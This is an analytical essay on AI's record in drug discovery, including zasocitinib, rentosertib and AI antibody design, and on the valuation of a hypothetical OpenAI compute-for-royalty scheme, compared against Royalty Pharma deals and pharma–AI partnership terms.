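In two large Phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, compared with 11–13% on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI. One trial enrolled 1,108 people and also compared the drug with apremilast, an existing pill. RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* reports that about 30% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin by week 16, and that the drug beat both placebo and apremilast. Serious adverse events were more common on zasocitinib (3%) than on placebo (less than 1%) or apremilast (1.5%), according to AJMC (2026). Takeda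 said the trials had raised no notable new safety concerns.

The FDA has accepted Takeda's zasocitinib application for priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Nimbus, which identified the compound in 2020, assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning together with physics-based simulation, which calculates the forces between atoms to predict how well a compound will fit a protein. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many reports will probably call it the first AI-designed medicine, but Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

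Software didn't find the target either. Bristol Myers Squibb had been selling another TYK2 drug, Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), for psoriasis since 2022. We therefore can't learn much from zasocitinib about whether AI can choose targets, but it is strong evidence that a better molecule matters. Takeda compared the two drugs in a third Phase 3 trial. At week 16, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) attributes the gap to the newer drug's greater selectivity for TYK2 and its longer-lasting effect on the inflammatory signal. Stein Gold was the trial's principal investigator, so she is well placed to judge but not neutral. Albergotti's argument leaves little room for this kind of gain, where better chemistry helps patients a lot because the target is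 already known to be right.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a better test of AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to select the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company's scientists went from identifying the target to nominating a candidate in about 18 months, and then tested the drug in 78 healthy volunteers, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Scientists had long studied TNIK, as Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* notes, but a lead investigator on the trials says nobody had linked it to fibrosis.

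*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the Phase 2a trial, a small early test of benefit in which 71 patients received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. In *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial, describes the drug as well tolerated at every dose.

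These results are encouraging, but four groups of about 18 people can't give a precise estimate. Insilico first announced a fall of 62.3 millilitres on placebo, as BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row* reported at the time. The later figure reduces the drug's advantage over placebo by about a quarter. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that patients live with for years.

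The Phase 3 trial should be much more informative. Insilico Medicine plans to give 320 patients either rentosertib once a day or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors will know who receives which. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. All 47 centres are in China, so approval in the United States might require more work.

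Other late-stage projects use AI in a narrower way. Generate Biomedicines used it to optimise GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, to bind tightly and last long enough to be injected every six months. The company is running two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results expected around the end of 2028. The target, a protein called TSLP, was again already well known.

Merck and Moderna have gone further, using AI to personalise treatment. Their software selects targets from a patient's tumour, and Moderna makes a matching mRNA treatment, which doctors give alongside Merck's existing cancer drug Keytruda. The companies have announced that a Phase 3 trial met its goals for keeping cancer from returning. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, call the trial perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, though they see that use more as a way to make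 decisions for individual patients than as a new way to develop drugs. The trial also wasn't designed to measure how much the AI added, which would have required a comparison with targets chosen another way.

Many AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got past an early trial. Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994. Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach didn't work well, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of such setbacks. These cases show that AI hasn't removed the usual reasons for failure, but they can't show that AI drugs do worse than ordinary ones, most of which also fail.

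### What the models predict well

The models' accuracy depends on the task and has risen quickly in protein design, so Albergotti's claim that they are "still very inaccurate" is too general.

An antibody drug, for example, has to attach to its target, and until recently programs that designed antibodies from scratch seldom produced one that did. On an investor's podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Chai Discovery's Bitter Lesson*, the founders of Chai Discovery said that about 0.1% of earlier designs, or one in 1,000, attached to their targets. They had hoped to reach 1% with their own model, Chai-2, and reported a rate of about 15%.

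These are the company's own figures, and the results behind the average varied a good deal between targets. Chai's 2025 technical report, *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, describes testing up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets and finding at least one binder for half of them. Finding binders at that rate with so few attempts is still a large advance, and it gives scientists enough working molecules to choose the one with the best other properties. Chai says it aims to shorten the process from nine months to nine days.

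Finding a molecule that binds to a target is an early step in making a drug. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. Saving nearly nine months is useful, but developing a drug takes more than ten years.

Albergotti's point about data is stronger when applied to disease. Protein structure was an unusually good problem for AI because scientists had spent decades collecting reliable answers and what a model learns from one species carries over to others. Shaywitz contrasts this with data from cells, where the result of an experiment can depend on the cell type, the dose and even the laboratory. Adding more data doesn't solve this, because if a test in cells is a poor guide to what happens in patients, more results will only measure the effect in cells more precisely.

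According to Shaywitz, Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, makes a related criticism that AI has become good at designing molecules, but often for the wrong biological targets. Even a dataset of hundreds of millions of cells may cover only a few of the ways a drug could disturb a cell, in only a few types of tissue. Biotech journalist Derek Lowe is more pessimistic. According to Primack and Rychlewski, he doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the existing data for AI, or even whether it can be done.

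### AI in the running of trials

Trials are expensive enough that even modest savings would be worthwhile. According to the cancer review cited above, taking an oncology drug through all three phases requires an average of 10.8 years and $671 million, including the cost of failures and of the capital tied up. Axios reports that OpenAI's policy paper on the life sciences cites an estimate that AI could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%. For such a cancer drug, that would be more than two years. A company would sell the drug for longer before its patents expired, a substantial gain for a successful medicine even if Albergotti is right that the gain isn't exponential.

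It is harder to say how a company would achieve this. Bijan Salehizadeh, a health-care investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that he expected AI to help mainly with statistics, the final preparation of data and the writing of regulatory documents. He doubted it would help with the larger costs of setting up trials at hundreds of hospitals, negotiating with them and recruiting patients. Shaywitz is more hopeful that AI can help find patients and choose hospitals, but points out that doctors still have to wait for the disease to run its course.

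The largest saving would come from not running trials that are going to fail. Researchers have built models to predict failures from the molecule, the disease and the trial's design. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a review of this work, reports that one model, HINT, scored 0.847 for Phase 3 but only 0.620 for Phase 2, where a good prediction would be most useful. The scores run from 0 to 1 and account for both false alarms and missed successes. Another model predicted approval fairly well, but its main predictors included the sponsor's record and the results of earlier trials, both of which a drug company already knows.

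### Better targets and better choice of patients

The best reply to Albergotti accepts most of his facts. If drugs fail mainly in Phase 2, and mainly because of the wrong target or the wrong trial patients, AI that improved those choices would be worth far more than AI that only sped up making molecules. Jayanth takes this view in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Boston Consulting Group's summary of a study by Jayatunga and colleagues. Jayanth expects work on targets to improve results in Phases 2 and 3.

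Bender and colleagues have doubts about AI's record, but their work gives the reply some support. According to Shaywitz, they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and probability of success across development, and found that raising clinical success had the greatest effect, especially around Phase 2. But most AI work is on finding molecules, where data are plentiful. The industry's choice of targets could also be improved. Koller found that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

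There is good evidence that drugs with better-supported targets are more likely to be approved. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drug programmes with and without support from human genetics, such as a finding that people with an unusual version of the target gene are more likely to have the disease. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market. The study didn't test AI, and drug companies already look for this kind of evidence. But it shows that information available before a trial can identify programmes that are much more likely to succeed, and AI would have to provide information of that kind.

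Choosing patients better could help in a similar way. Suppose a drug works in only a fifth of the people with a disease. In an ordinary trial the benefit might be too diluted to detect, but even a small trial could succeed if it were limited to likely responders. A model might identify those patients from their genes or blood tests. Koller also expects better biological measurements to show earlier whether a drug is reaching its target and affecting the disease, so that companies could abandon failures sooner.

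Somebody first has to show that the early measurement predicts the later outcome. Shaywitz, who worked on this problem at Merck nearly two decades ago, recalls that a company wanted a lot of validation before it would stop a project because of a biomarker (a biological sign, such as the level of a protein in the blood). Regulators ask for even more before they accept a biomarker in place of evidence that a drug directly benefits patients.

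The reply's main uncertainty, as it applies to OpenAI, is whether a model could find better targets by reasoning over what scientists already know. Altman's suggestion of spending billions of dollars on inference for a disease assumes that it could, at least sometimes. The choice of TNIK for lung fibrosis is a promising but still unproven example. Koller thinks too much of the relevant biology is missing from existing data and that scientists will have to measure it, especially in brain diseases, where animal results are a poor guide to people. If she is right, the extra computing would be useful mainly alongside new experiments on human cells and tissue.

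## What a royalty on a future drug is worth

A 3% royalty on a successful medicine can bring in tens of millions of dollars a year. On a drug that is only entering trials, the same royalty is worth far less, because the drug will probably fail and, if it succeeds, the money will take about a decade to arrive. Investors allow for both with a calculation called risk-adjusted present value:

Value today = r × p × Σ [ Sₜ ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ ]

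Here r is the royalty rate and p is the chance that the drug reaches the market. Sₜ is the drug's sales in year t, counting from today. The discount rate, d, is the yearly return the investor wants for waiting. The Σ means the investor does the division for each year the drug sells, then adds up the results.

Dividing by (1 + d)ᵗ accounts for the wait. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of $259 due in ten years is worth about $100 now, because $100 invested today at 10% would grow to about $259 by then. The discount rate shouldn't include an extra allowance for failed trials, because the chance of approval already accounts for that risk.

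### A single candidate

A hypothetical drug candidate enters trials today with an 8% chance of approval, slightly better than the industry average of 6.7% in Norstella's figures. If it succeeds, it sells $700 million a year in years 11 to 20, and then cheaper copies take its market. OpenAI has a 3% royalty and wants a return of 10% a year.

A successful drug would pay OpenAI $21 million a year, or $210 million in all. Multiplying by the 8% chance of approval reduces that to $16.8 million, and discounting for the wait reduces it to about $4 million. The payment in year 11 contributes $590,000 of this, and the equal payment in year 20 contributes only $250,000.

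OpenAI would have a 92% chance of receiving nothing from such a drug and an 8% chance of receiving $210 million. The $4 million is the most that an investor wanting a 10% return should pay for the royalty today.

If OpenAI spent $50 million on compute, that $50 million would have to produce about 13 of these candidates for OpenAI to recover it. If it produced only one, the royalty would have to be near 38%. Even if approval were certain, a 3% royalty on one candidate would be worth about $49.7 million, just short of the amount spent.

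The result also depends on how OpenAI measures its spending. If $50 million is its public list price and the computing costs OpenAI half as much, it would need only about six candidates. But when OpenAI is short of computing capacity, the full price is the better measure, because another customer would have paid it.

The example favors OpenAI by assuming that the candidate is ready for trials on the day OpenAI pays for the compute. Much of the work described earlier, such as choosing targets and designing molecules, comes years before trials. If OpenAI paid three years before the first trial, the royalty would be worth about $3 million at the time of payment, and even less after allowing for candidates that fail in animal tests.

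The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value of the royalty today | Candidates needed to recover $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 million | 13 |
| Chance of approval 6.7% | $3.3 million | 15 |
| Chance of approval 17.7% | $8.8 million | 6 |
| Ten years of sales, starting in year 6 | $6.4 million | 8 |
| Ten years of sales, starting in year 16 | $2.5 million | 20 |
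| Sales start in year 9 and still end in year 20 | $5.3 million | 9 |
| Sales of $350 million a year | $2.0 million | 25 |
| Sales of $3 billion a year | $17.1 million | 3 |
| Discount rate 15% | $2.1 million | 24 |

An approval rate of 17.7%, the most favourable of those worked out earlier for AI-discovered drugs, would roughly double the royalty's value. Launching two years earlier, about the time OpenAI's policy paper suggests AI could save in trials, would add a third. Most of that gain comes from receiving the money sooner, and the rest from two more years of sales before the patents expire. If AI achieved both, the royalty would be worth about $11 million.

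Sales make the largest difference in the table. AI might improve a candidate's odds, but it can't change how many people have the disease, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to prefer projects with very large markets.

### A billion dollars of inference

Altman spoke of spending billions of dollars on inference, which is a much larger bet. Suppose OpenAI spends $1 billion on one drug for a 3% royalty, with the same timing and discount rate as before. Even if the drug were certain to succeed, OpenAI would need it to sell about $14 billion a year for ten years to break even. Vertex's five cystic fibrosis medicines had combined sales of $11.7 billion in 2025, according to Royalty Pharma's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of the largest buyer of drug royalties.

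With an 8% chance of approval, the necessary sales rise to about $176 billion a year. The same filing cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for worldwide prescription drug sales in 2025, so one drug would need about a seventh of the market.

After allowing for risk and delay, all future sales of the $700 million drug are worth $133 million today. Even a 100% royalty would recover only 13% of OpenAI's spending.

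If the billion instead produced many candidates, OpenAI would need about 250 of them, each as good as the one in the example. Jayatunga and colleagues counted only 75 drugs in trials from all the AI companies they studied, so 250 from one spending programme would be extraordinary.

Altman presumably had a better-than-average drug in mind. If the computing led to a treatment with a 30% chance of approval and sales of $10 billion a year, a royalty of about 14% would recover the $1 billion. But a 30% chance is more than four times the industry average, and OpenAI would have to be confident of it before any patient had taken the drug. Royalties of about 14% exist, but their original owners have usually contributed much more than computing, often the drug itself.

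### Spreading the risk

OpenAI could reduce the risk by taking royalties on many drugs. With 13 candidates like the one in the example, it should expect about one approval, but there is still a 34% chance that all of them fail. With 100 candidates, it should expect eight approvals, would usually get between three and 13, and would almost certainly get at least one.

The average value of each royalty stays at $4 million however many OpenAI holds. If the compute for each candidate cost $5 million, OpenAI would lose about $1 million per candidate on average. It might get lucky and make a large profit on a single candidate, but across 100 it would probably lose something like $100 million. Holding many royalties makes the total return more predictable, which helps only if each royalty is worth more on average than it costs.

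More predictable income can still be useful, because lenders and investors may accept a lower return for it. In the example, a buyer who wanted a 15% annual return would pay $2.1 million for the royalty, while one who accepted 10% would pay almost twice as much for the same expected payments.

These calculations assume that drugs succeed or fail independently of each other, which may be wrong for drugs discovered with the same model. If the model consistently overrated a certain type of target, many of the candidates could fail in Phase 2 for the same reason. OpenAI would reduce this risk by choosing projects in different diseases, run by companies that choose targets in different ways.

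Sales are also very uneven among drugs that succeed. Royalty Pharma has royalties on more than 35 marketed products, but cystic fibrosis medicines alone accounted for $917 million of its $3.25 billion in receipts in 2025. A portfolio without one great success would do much worse than the average suggests.

### The companies that buy royalties for cash

Investors have bought drug royalties for decades, and the prices they pay are a useful check on the formula. Royalty Pharma, founded in 1996, estimates that buyers announced $10 billion of these deals in 2025 and that its own share of the market since 2020 is about 48%.

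In many of its deals, Royalty Pharma buys a royalty that a university or biotechnology company received for licensing a drug to a larger company. In others, called synthetic royalties, it pays the company developing or selling the drug for a new royalty. Altman's proposal is close to a synthetic royalty, except that OpenAI would provide compute instead of cash.

The biggest difference is when the investor commits. Royalty Pharma concentrates on approved drugs and on candidates with strong evidence that they work in patients, "avoiding the risks associated with early-stage R&D". Between 2012 and 2025 it spent $17.9 billion on approved products and $9.6 billion on products still in development. OpenAI would usually supply its AI before any of this evidence exists.

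Royalty Pharma is also selective. In LSEG StreetEvents' *Q4 2025 Royalty Pharma PLC Earnings Call* (2026), the company's executives said it looked at more than 480 possible deals in 2025, examined 109 in depth, made 35 proposals and completed eight.

Of the $9.6 billion the company put into unapproved products, $6.5 billion went to drugs that regulators had approved by the end of 2025, $0.7 billion to drugs that weren't approved, and $2.4 billion to products still in development. The company describes this as a 90% success rate, which is based on dollars invested rather than the number of drugs and excludes the products still in development. It also made some of the purchases after successful Phase 3 trials, when most of the risk was gone. The record is therefore good evidence that waiting and choosing carefully can work, but a poor guide to how a royalty on a newly designed molecule would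 perform.

The rates in Royalty Pharma's annual report vary widely, and many change as sales grow.

| Drug | Use | Royalty rate | Expected end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabometyx | Kidney, liver and thyroid cancers | 3% | 2026–2029 |
| Tremfya | Psoriasis and bowel disease | About 4% | 2031–2032 |
| Trelegy | Lung disease and asthma | 6.5%, rising to 10% | 2029–2030 |
| Trikafta | Cystic fibrosis | Slightly over 9% | No fixed end; patent expected to expire in 2037 |
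| Voranigo | Brain cancer | 15% of US sales, falling to 12% above $1 billion | 2038 |
| Tysabri | Multiple sclerosis | 18%, rising to 25% above $2 billion | No fixed end |

The company estimates that its unapproved drugs would reach combined peak sales of more than $43 billion a year if all of them succeed, which would bring it about $2.1 billion in royalties, according to LSEG StreetEvents. That is an average royalty of just under 5%. The 3% in the example is at the low end of this portfolio's range.

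A recent purchase shows how much a royalty can be worth once a drug is approved. Wilder (2026) reports in *Royalty Pharma Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* that Royalty Pharma agreed to pay AstraZeneca $100 million for a 3% royalty on worldwide sales of Zoryve, an approved skin treatment. Zoryve should sell more than $500 million in 2026, so the royalty would pay about $15 million a year even if sales stopped growing.

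That is 25 times the value of the 3% royalty in the example. The formula gives a similar gap. If the example's drug were already approved and began its ten years of sales next year, the royalty would be worth about $129 million instead of $4 million. The risk of failure reduces the royalty's value to OpenAI much more than the delay does. Removing the risk makes the royalty 12.5 times as valuable, and removing the ten-year wait multiplies its value by another 2.6.

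Royalty Pharma also paid $100 million for a 1% royalty on Mimrylo, which the FDA approved in August 2026 to treat a chronic blood disorder. The rate falls to 0.75% on yearly sales above $1.5 billion, and Royalty Pharma could also receive up to $23 million in milestone payments. The price per percentage point is higher than for Zoryve, but would make sense if sales approach the peak of $1–2 billion a year that Takeda, the drug's maker, expects.

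Royalty Pharma often limits what it can lose on a drug that isn't yet approved. In July 2026 it bought part of a royalty on cliramitug, a heart drug in Phase 3, for up to $425 million, but paid only $125 million upfront (Royalty Pharma, 2026). Its funding for Revolution Medicines, a cancer drug company, comes in five instalments of $250 million. Revolution had to reach a clinical milestone to receive the second, and can choose to take the later ones if it meets further conditions.

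Some contracts require the drug company to pay Royalty Pharma even after a failure. Royalty Pharma gave the heart-drug company Cytokinetics $100 million for development. If the Phase 3 trial of one of Cytokinetics' drugs isn't positive within an agreed time, Cytokinetics must pay Royalty Pharma $230 million over 22 quarters. This is much closer to a loan than to Altman's idea, at least as he described it.

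Even so, late-stage investments can go wrong. Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen failed its Phase 3 trial in 2026. Royalty Pharma's $500 million funding agreement with the biotechnology company Ionis covered royalties on both pelacarsen and Spinraza, an established drug for a muscle-wasting disease. Royalty Pharma keeps the Spinraza royalty until it has collected $475 million or $550 million, depending on later events. It could get back roughly what it paid, though over several years and with little profit.

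The company sometimes invests earlier. In January 2026 it agreed to provide up to $500 million for a Teva drug for vitiligo, a disease that causes patches of skin to lose their colour. The results of a Phase 1b trial were not yet available, but the drug was already being tested in patients.

Royalty Pharma's return on invested capital has averaged about 15% a year since 2019. It was 15.8% in 2025, with some help from a one-off sale of bonds, and 14.3% in the 12 months to September 2026, Wilder reports. These returns suggest that the 10% discount rate in the example is a modest return to ask for on a much riskier royalty. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because Royalty Pharma's figures measure a whole portfolio's cash income against the money invested in it.

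### Paying this year's compute bill

OpenAI has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity years before a royalty produces any income. If it spent $50 million a year on projects like the one in the example, it would have spent $500 million by the time the first royalty arrived ten years later. Even if each year's group of drug candidates were a sound investment, OpenAI would have to find that cash somewhere else.

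OpenAI could sell its royalties early. Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA and helps drug companies discover antibodies, did this in October 2024. It sold half of its future milestone payments and royalties from existing partnerships to XOMA Royalty, a specialist buyer, for $15 million in cash (Twist Bioscience, 2024). Twist kept the fees its partners pay for its services.

The sale covered more than 60 early-stage programmes with 30 partners, according to XOMA Royalty (2024). At that price, all of Twist's rights were worth about $30 million, or at most $500,000 per programme, which is an eighth of the value in the example. The comparison is rough, because Twist's programmes may have been further from the market or carried lower royalties. Twist's price is probably the closest market price to what OpenAI could expect, because Twist also supplies a discovery tool and leaves later development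 to its partners. At $500,000 per programme, OpenAI would need rights in about 100 programmes to raise $50 million, and about 2,000 to raise $1 billion.

Buyers of such early royalties may also be too small to finance Altman's plan. XOMA Royalty had $85.6 million in unrestricted cash and $272 million in total assets at the end of March 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Ligand Pharmaceuticals, a larger company, bought XOMA that summer, as Insider Monkey's *Ligand Pharmaceuticals (LGND)* (2026) reports. Ligand may be able to spend more, but a billion dollars for untested drugs would still be a tenth of the total that buyers announced in 2025, and most of that total went to much safer products.

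OpenAI might instead borrow against the royalties. Royalty Pharma had $8.8 billion of debt in September 2026, but it can pay the interest from its royalty income. It expects to collect about $3.5 billion this year, mostly from drugs already on the market. Royalties on drugs in early trials would provide no income to pay interest, so lenders would probably rely on OpenAI's other income.

OpenAI would get a much better price for a royalty if it waited until the drug had succeeded in Phase 2. According to Norstella's figures, about half of the drugs that succeed in Phase 2 reach the market. If the example's drug passed Phase 2 after five years, its royalty would then be worth about $41 million, enough to interest a company such as Royalty Pharma. But only about one in six of the candidates would get that far, and OpenAI would have paid for the compute on all of them five years earlier.

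## What drug companies already pay for AI discovery

Drug companies have already agreed to pay AI companies royalties, often at two or three times the 3% rate in the example. Isomorphic Labs, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, could receive 10% or more of a drug's sales under its contracts with Eli Lilly and Novartis. But drug companies usually pay such royalties to a partner that does much of the work of finding the molecule, and they also pay that partner cash at signing.

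### The terms

Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced its first agreement with a drug company, Lilly, in January 2024. Lilly would pay $45 million upfront for help in discovering small-molecule drugs against several targets. Isomorphic could also receive up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments and a royalty rising to the low double digits. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, said that Isomorphic would contribute its own models, including a new version of the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and "access to massive computing power". Altman suggested that OpenAI could provide similar computing power. Isomorphic also supplies specialised models and designs drugs full time, and Lilly paid it cash upfront in addition to any later royalty.

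The contract with Novartis is similar. Goodwin, the law firm that advised Isomorphic, reports in *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024) that it covers three undisclosed targets. Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront and some of the research costs. A year later Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced that the two companies would add up to three more programmes on the same financial terms. The extension is decent evidence that Novartis liked the early work, but not that the work will produce a medicine.

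Exscientia, a British company that designed drugs with AI, signed a broader contract with Sanofi in January 2022, covering up to 15 small-molecule drug candidates for cancer and immune diseases. Exscientia would help find targets, design molecules and improve them until one was ready to become a drug candidate, testing compounds on patient tissue along the way. Sanofi would then take over animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and sales (Exscientia, 2022). The US company Recursion bought Exscientia in 2024 and now holds this contract.

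Recursion had signed its own large contract in December 2021, with Roche and Roche's subsidiary Genentech. Recursion's main task was to produce data. Its researchers switch off genes in cells, or expose the cells to chemicals, and photograph the results. Machine learning then groups similar-looking changes. If switching off two genes changes cells in the same way, the genes may belong to the same biological process, and one of them might be a useful drug target. Recursion calls the resulting dataset a Phenomap. It told US regulators that, under the contract, it would build these maps for areas of neuroscience and one gastrointestinal cancer, and then refine them with Roche.

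Two other deals involve companies with research in China. In 2026 Lilly agreed to license a group of early drug candidates from Insilico, the company behind rentosertib. The deal was reportedly worth up to $2.75 billion, including about $115 million upfront. Albergotti also noted that Pfizer, Sanofi and AstraZeneca had signed major deals with Chinese biotechnology companies that use AI. Under AstraZeneca's June 2025 agreement with CSPC, for example, the Shijiazhuang drug maker uses AI to look for oral drugs for chronic diseases.

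| Deal | Upfront payment | Maximum milestones | Royalty | Laboratory work | Who develops or sells the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic and Lilly | $45 million | $1.7 billion | Up to low double digits | Not specified in the announcement | Lilly, by implication |
| Isomorphic and Novartis | $37.5 million | $1.2 billion | Mid-single to low double digits | Novartis pays some research costs | Novartis, by implication |
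| Recursion and Roche | $150 million | More than $300 million for each of up to 40 programmes | Up to high single digits | Recursion builds the maps; it tests targets with Genentech | Roche or Genentech, if it takes up a programme |
| Exscientia (now Recursion) and Sanofi | $100 million | $5.2 billion | High single digits to mid-teens; up to 21% with co-funding | Exscientia until a candidate is chosen, then Sanofi | Sanofi, under licence |
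| Insilico and Lilly | About $115 million | About $2.6 billion | Tiered | Insilico discovered the candidates | Lilly, under licence |
| CSPC and AstraZeneca | $110 million | $5.2 billion | Single digits | CSPC, in the discovery stage | AstraZeneca, if it takes up a licence |

Most of these royalties are tiered, so the rate rises with sales. If a contract paid 8% on the first $500 million of yearly sales and 12% above that, a drug with $1 billion in yearly sales would generate $100 million in royalties, or 10% overall. A drug with low sales might never leave the lowest tier, so a royalty of "up to low double digits" could be much lower in practice.

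The column on who develops or sells the drug also doesn't show whether the drug company owns the patents on the molecule or holds an exclusive licence from a partner that owns them. This is often unclear from the announcements. The difference may not affect the royalty much, but it matters if the drug company drops the project, because a partner that still owns the patents may be able to develop the molecule without that company.

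### Why the totals are misleading

News reports usually lead with the most a deal could pay. In Vivo's *Deals In Depth*, for example, put the Roche contract at a potential $12.4 billion. That figure is the sum of $12 billion for forty programmes at $300 million each, the $150 million upfront payment, and a possible $250 million in fees for as many as sixteen maps.

Recursion would receive the whole amount only if Roche started all forty programmes and every one became an approved drug with high sales. Roche is not obliged to start all forty. At the industry's usual success rates, forty drugs entering Phase 1 would produce two or three approvals.

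In all six deals, the upfront payment is about 1% to 4% of the maximum payout. Endpoints News' *Alphabet's Isomorphic inks first pharma deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis* lists $83 million upfront and $2.9 billion in milestones in its headline, which is more informative than a single total of $3 billion.

A partner should expect to receive little of the rest, as a hypothetical programme shows. Suppose the contract offers $300 million in milestones, and a third of new programmes produce a drug that enters Phase 1. Assume that the drug then has the ordinary success rates in Norstella's figures, and that half of approved drugs sell enough to trigger the last payment. The final column multiplies each payment by the chance of receiving it and discounts the result at 10% a year.

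| Event | Payment | Chance of reaching it | Years after signing | Value at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 begins | $5 million | 33% | 3 | $1.25 million |
| Phase 2 begins | $15 million | 16% | 5 | $1.46 million |
| Phase 3 begins | $40 million | 4.4% | 8 | $0.82 million |
| Approval | $90 million | 2.2% | 13 | $0.58 million |
| High yearly sales | $150 million | 1.1% | 18 | $0.30 million |
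| Total | $300 million | | | $4.41 million |

The milestones are worth about 1.5% of their advertised total. Even without discounting, the expected payments would come to only $9.4 million. The two largest payments make up four-fifths of the advertised total but only a fifth of the value, because so few programmes reach them.

The same method gives a rough value for each part of Isomorphic's contract with Novartis. The upfront payment is $12.5 million for each of the three targets. If the $400 million in possible milestones per target follows the pattern above, it is worth about $6 million at signing. A 10% royalty on the drug from the earlier example, with sales of $700 million a year, is worth about $2.8 million. The real payment schedule could differ considerably, and a drug with much larger sales would make the royalty more valuable. Still, the upfront payment is probably worth more than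 the milestones and royalty together. If OpenAI took only a royalty, it might be taking the smallest part of the usual price.

### What Recursion has received

By August 2026, more than four years into its contract with Roche and Genentech, Recursion had earned $216 million in upfront and milestone payments from them, according to Recursion (2026). That is less than 2% of the advertised total of $12.4 billion.

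Of the $216 million, $150 million was paid upfront. Another $30 million came when Roche and Genentech took up a map of nerve cells, which Recursion says required growing more than a trillion neurons. Recursion (2025) announced a second $30 million payment for a map of microglia, the brain's immune cells. The rest comes to about $6 million. So nearly all the money paid after signing has been for data about cells, and Roche owed it whether or not the data ever led to a drug.

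Genentech took up its first neuroscience target from the collaboration in 2026. Recursion had proposed targets from its map, and the two companies then tested whether changing each one affected the relevant biological process, the cell's function and finally signs of the disease. Recursion's chemists can now start looking for a molecule with the help of its software. The project is at the very beginning of drug discovery, so any royalty is probably more than a decade away.

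The Sanofi contract has paid a similar share of its maximum. Recursion had earned $134 million from it by August 2026, including the original $100 million. The other $34 million includes an upfront payment for an existing Exscientia programme that Sanofi later added to the contract, so not all of it was for successful research. Exscientia said this programme came with up to $45 million in upfront and early milestone payments, but did not say how much was upfront.

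Individual milestone payments have been small. Exscientia (2024) reported $15 million for advancing two programmes, with more than $600 million that could still be earned on them. In February 2026 Recursion received $4 million for the fifth milestone in its Sanofi collaboration. In October it received another $10 million, according to Insider Monkey's *Recursion (RXRX) Enters New Growth Phase as Sanofi Kicks Off Drug Collab*, which would bring the Sanofi total to $144 million. Recursion's share price rose by as much as 17.9% that day, presumably because investors cared more about the evidence of progress than about the $10 million.

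Recursion said it had received more than $500 million in upfront and milestone payments across all its partnerships by November 2025. It also said it could still earn up to $20 billion in milestones, about forty times as much as its partners had paid. The money already paid is better evidence of demand for AI discovery than any headline total.

The payments also arrive irregularly. In the first half of 2026, Recursion's partners paid it $4 million, while its cash operating costs were $191 million. Its reported revenue was higher, at $14.1 million, because accounting rules spread an upfront payment over the years the company does the work. In June it still had $140 million in "unearned revenue" on its books, mostly from money partners had already paid. A reader who looks only at revenue could mistake an old upfront payment for new business.

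### Schrödinger and Nimbus

Schrödinger, a New York company, is probably the best precedent for OpenAI because it sells a general tool and also takes shares in drug projects. Its software predicts properties of a compound, such as how well it will bind to a target. Drug companies that license the software pay a fee and use it on whatever projects they like, and Schrödinger doesn't get a share of the drugs they discover.

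Schrödinger can receive equity, milestone payments or royalties only when it does more than supply its software. In collaborations, its own chemists work on particular targets, and in some cases it has helped start the company that will own the drug.

In November 2024, Novartis, already a large customer for Schrödinger's software, signed two agreements with the company. One expanded its use of the software. The other was for research on several targets, for which Novartis paid $150 million upfront and agreed to pay up to about $2.3 billion in milestones, plus royalties from the mid-single to low double digits. The royalties apply to projects where Schrödinger helps find the drug, and Novartis still pays for the software separately.

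Schrödinger's largest success came from its equity in Nimbus Therapeutics, which it founded with the investment firm Atlas Venture in 2009. Nimbus had few laboratories of its own and relied on contractors to make and test compounds, while Schrödinger supplied software and computational chemists. One of the companies' projects produced zasocitinib, the psoriasis drug now under FDA review.

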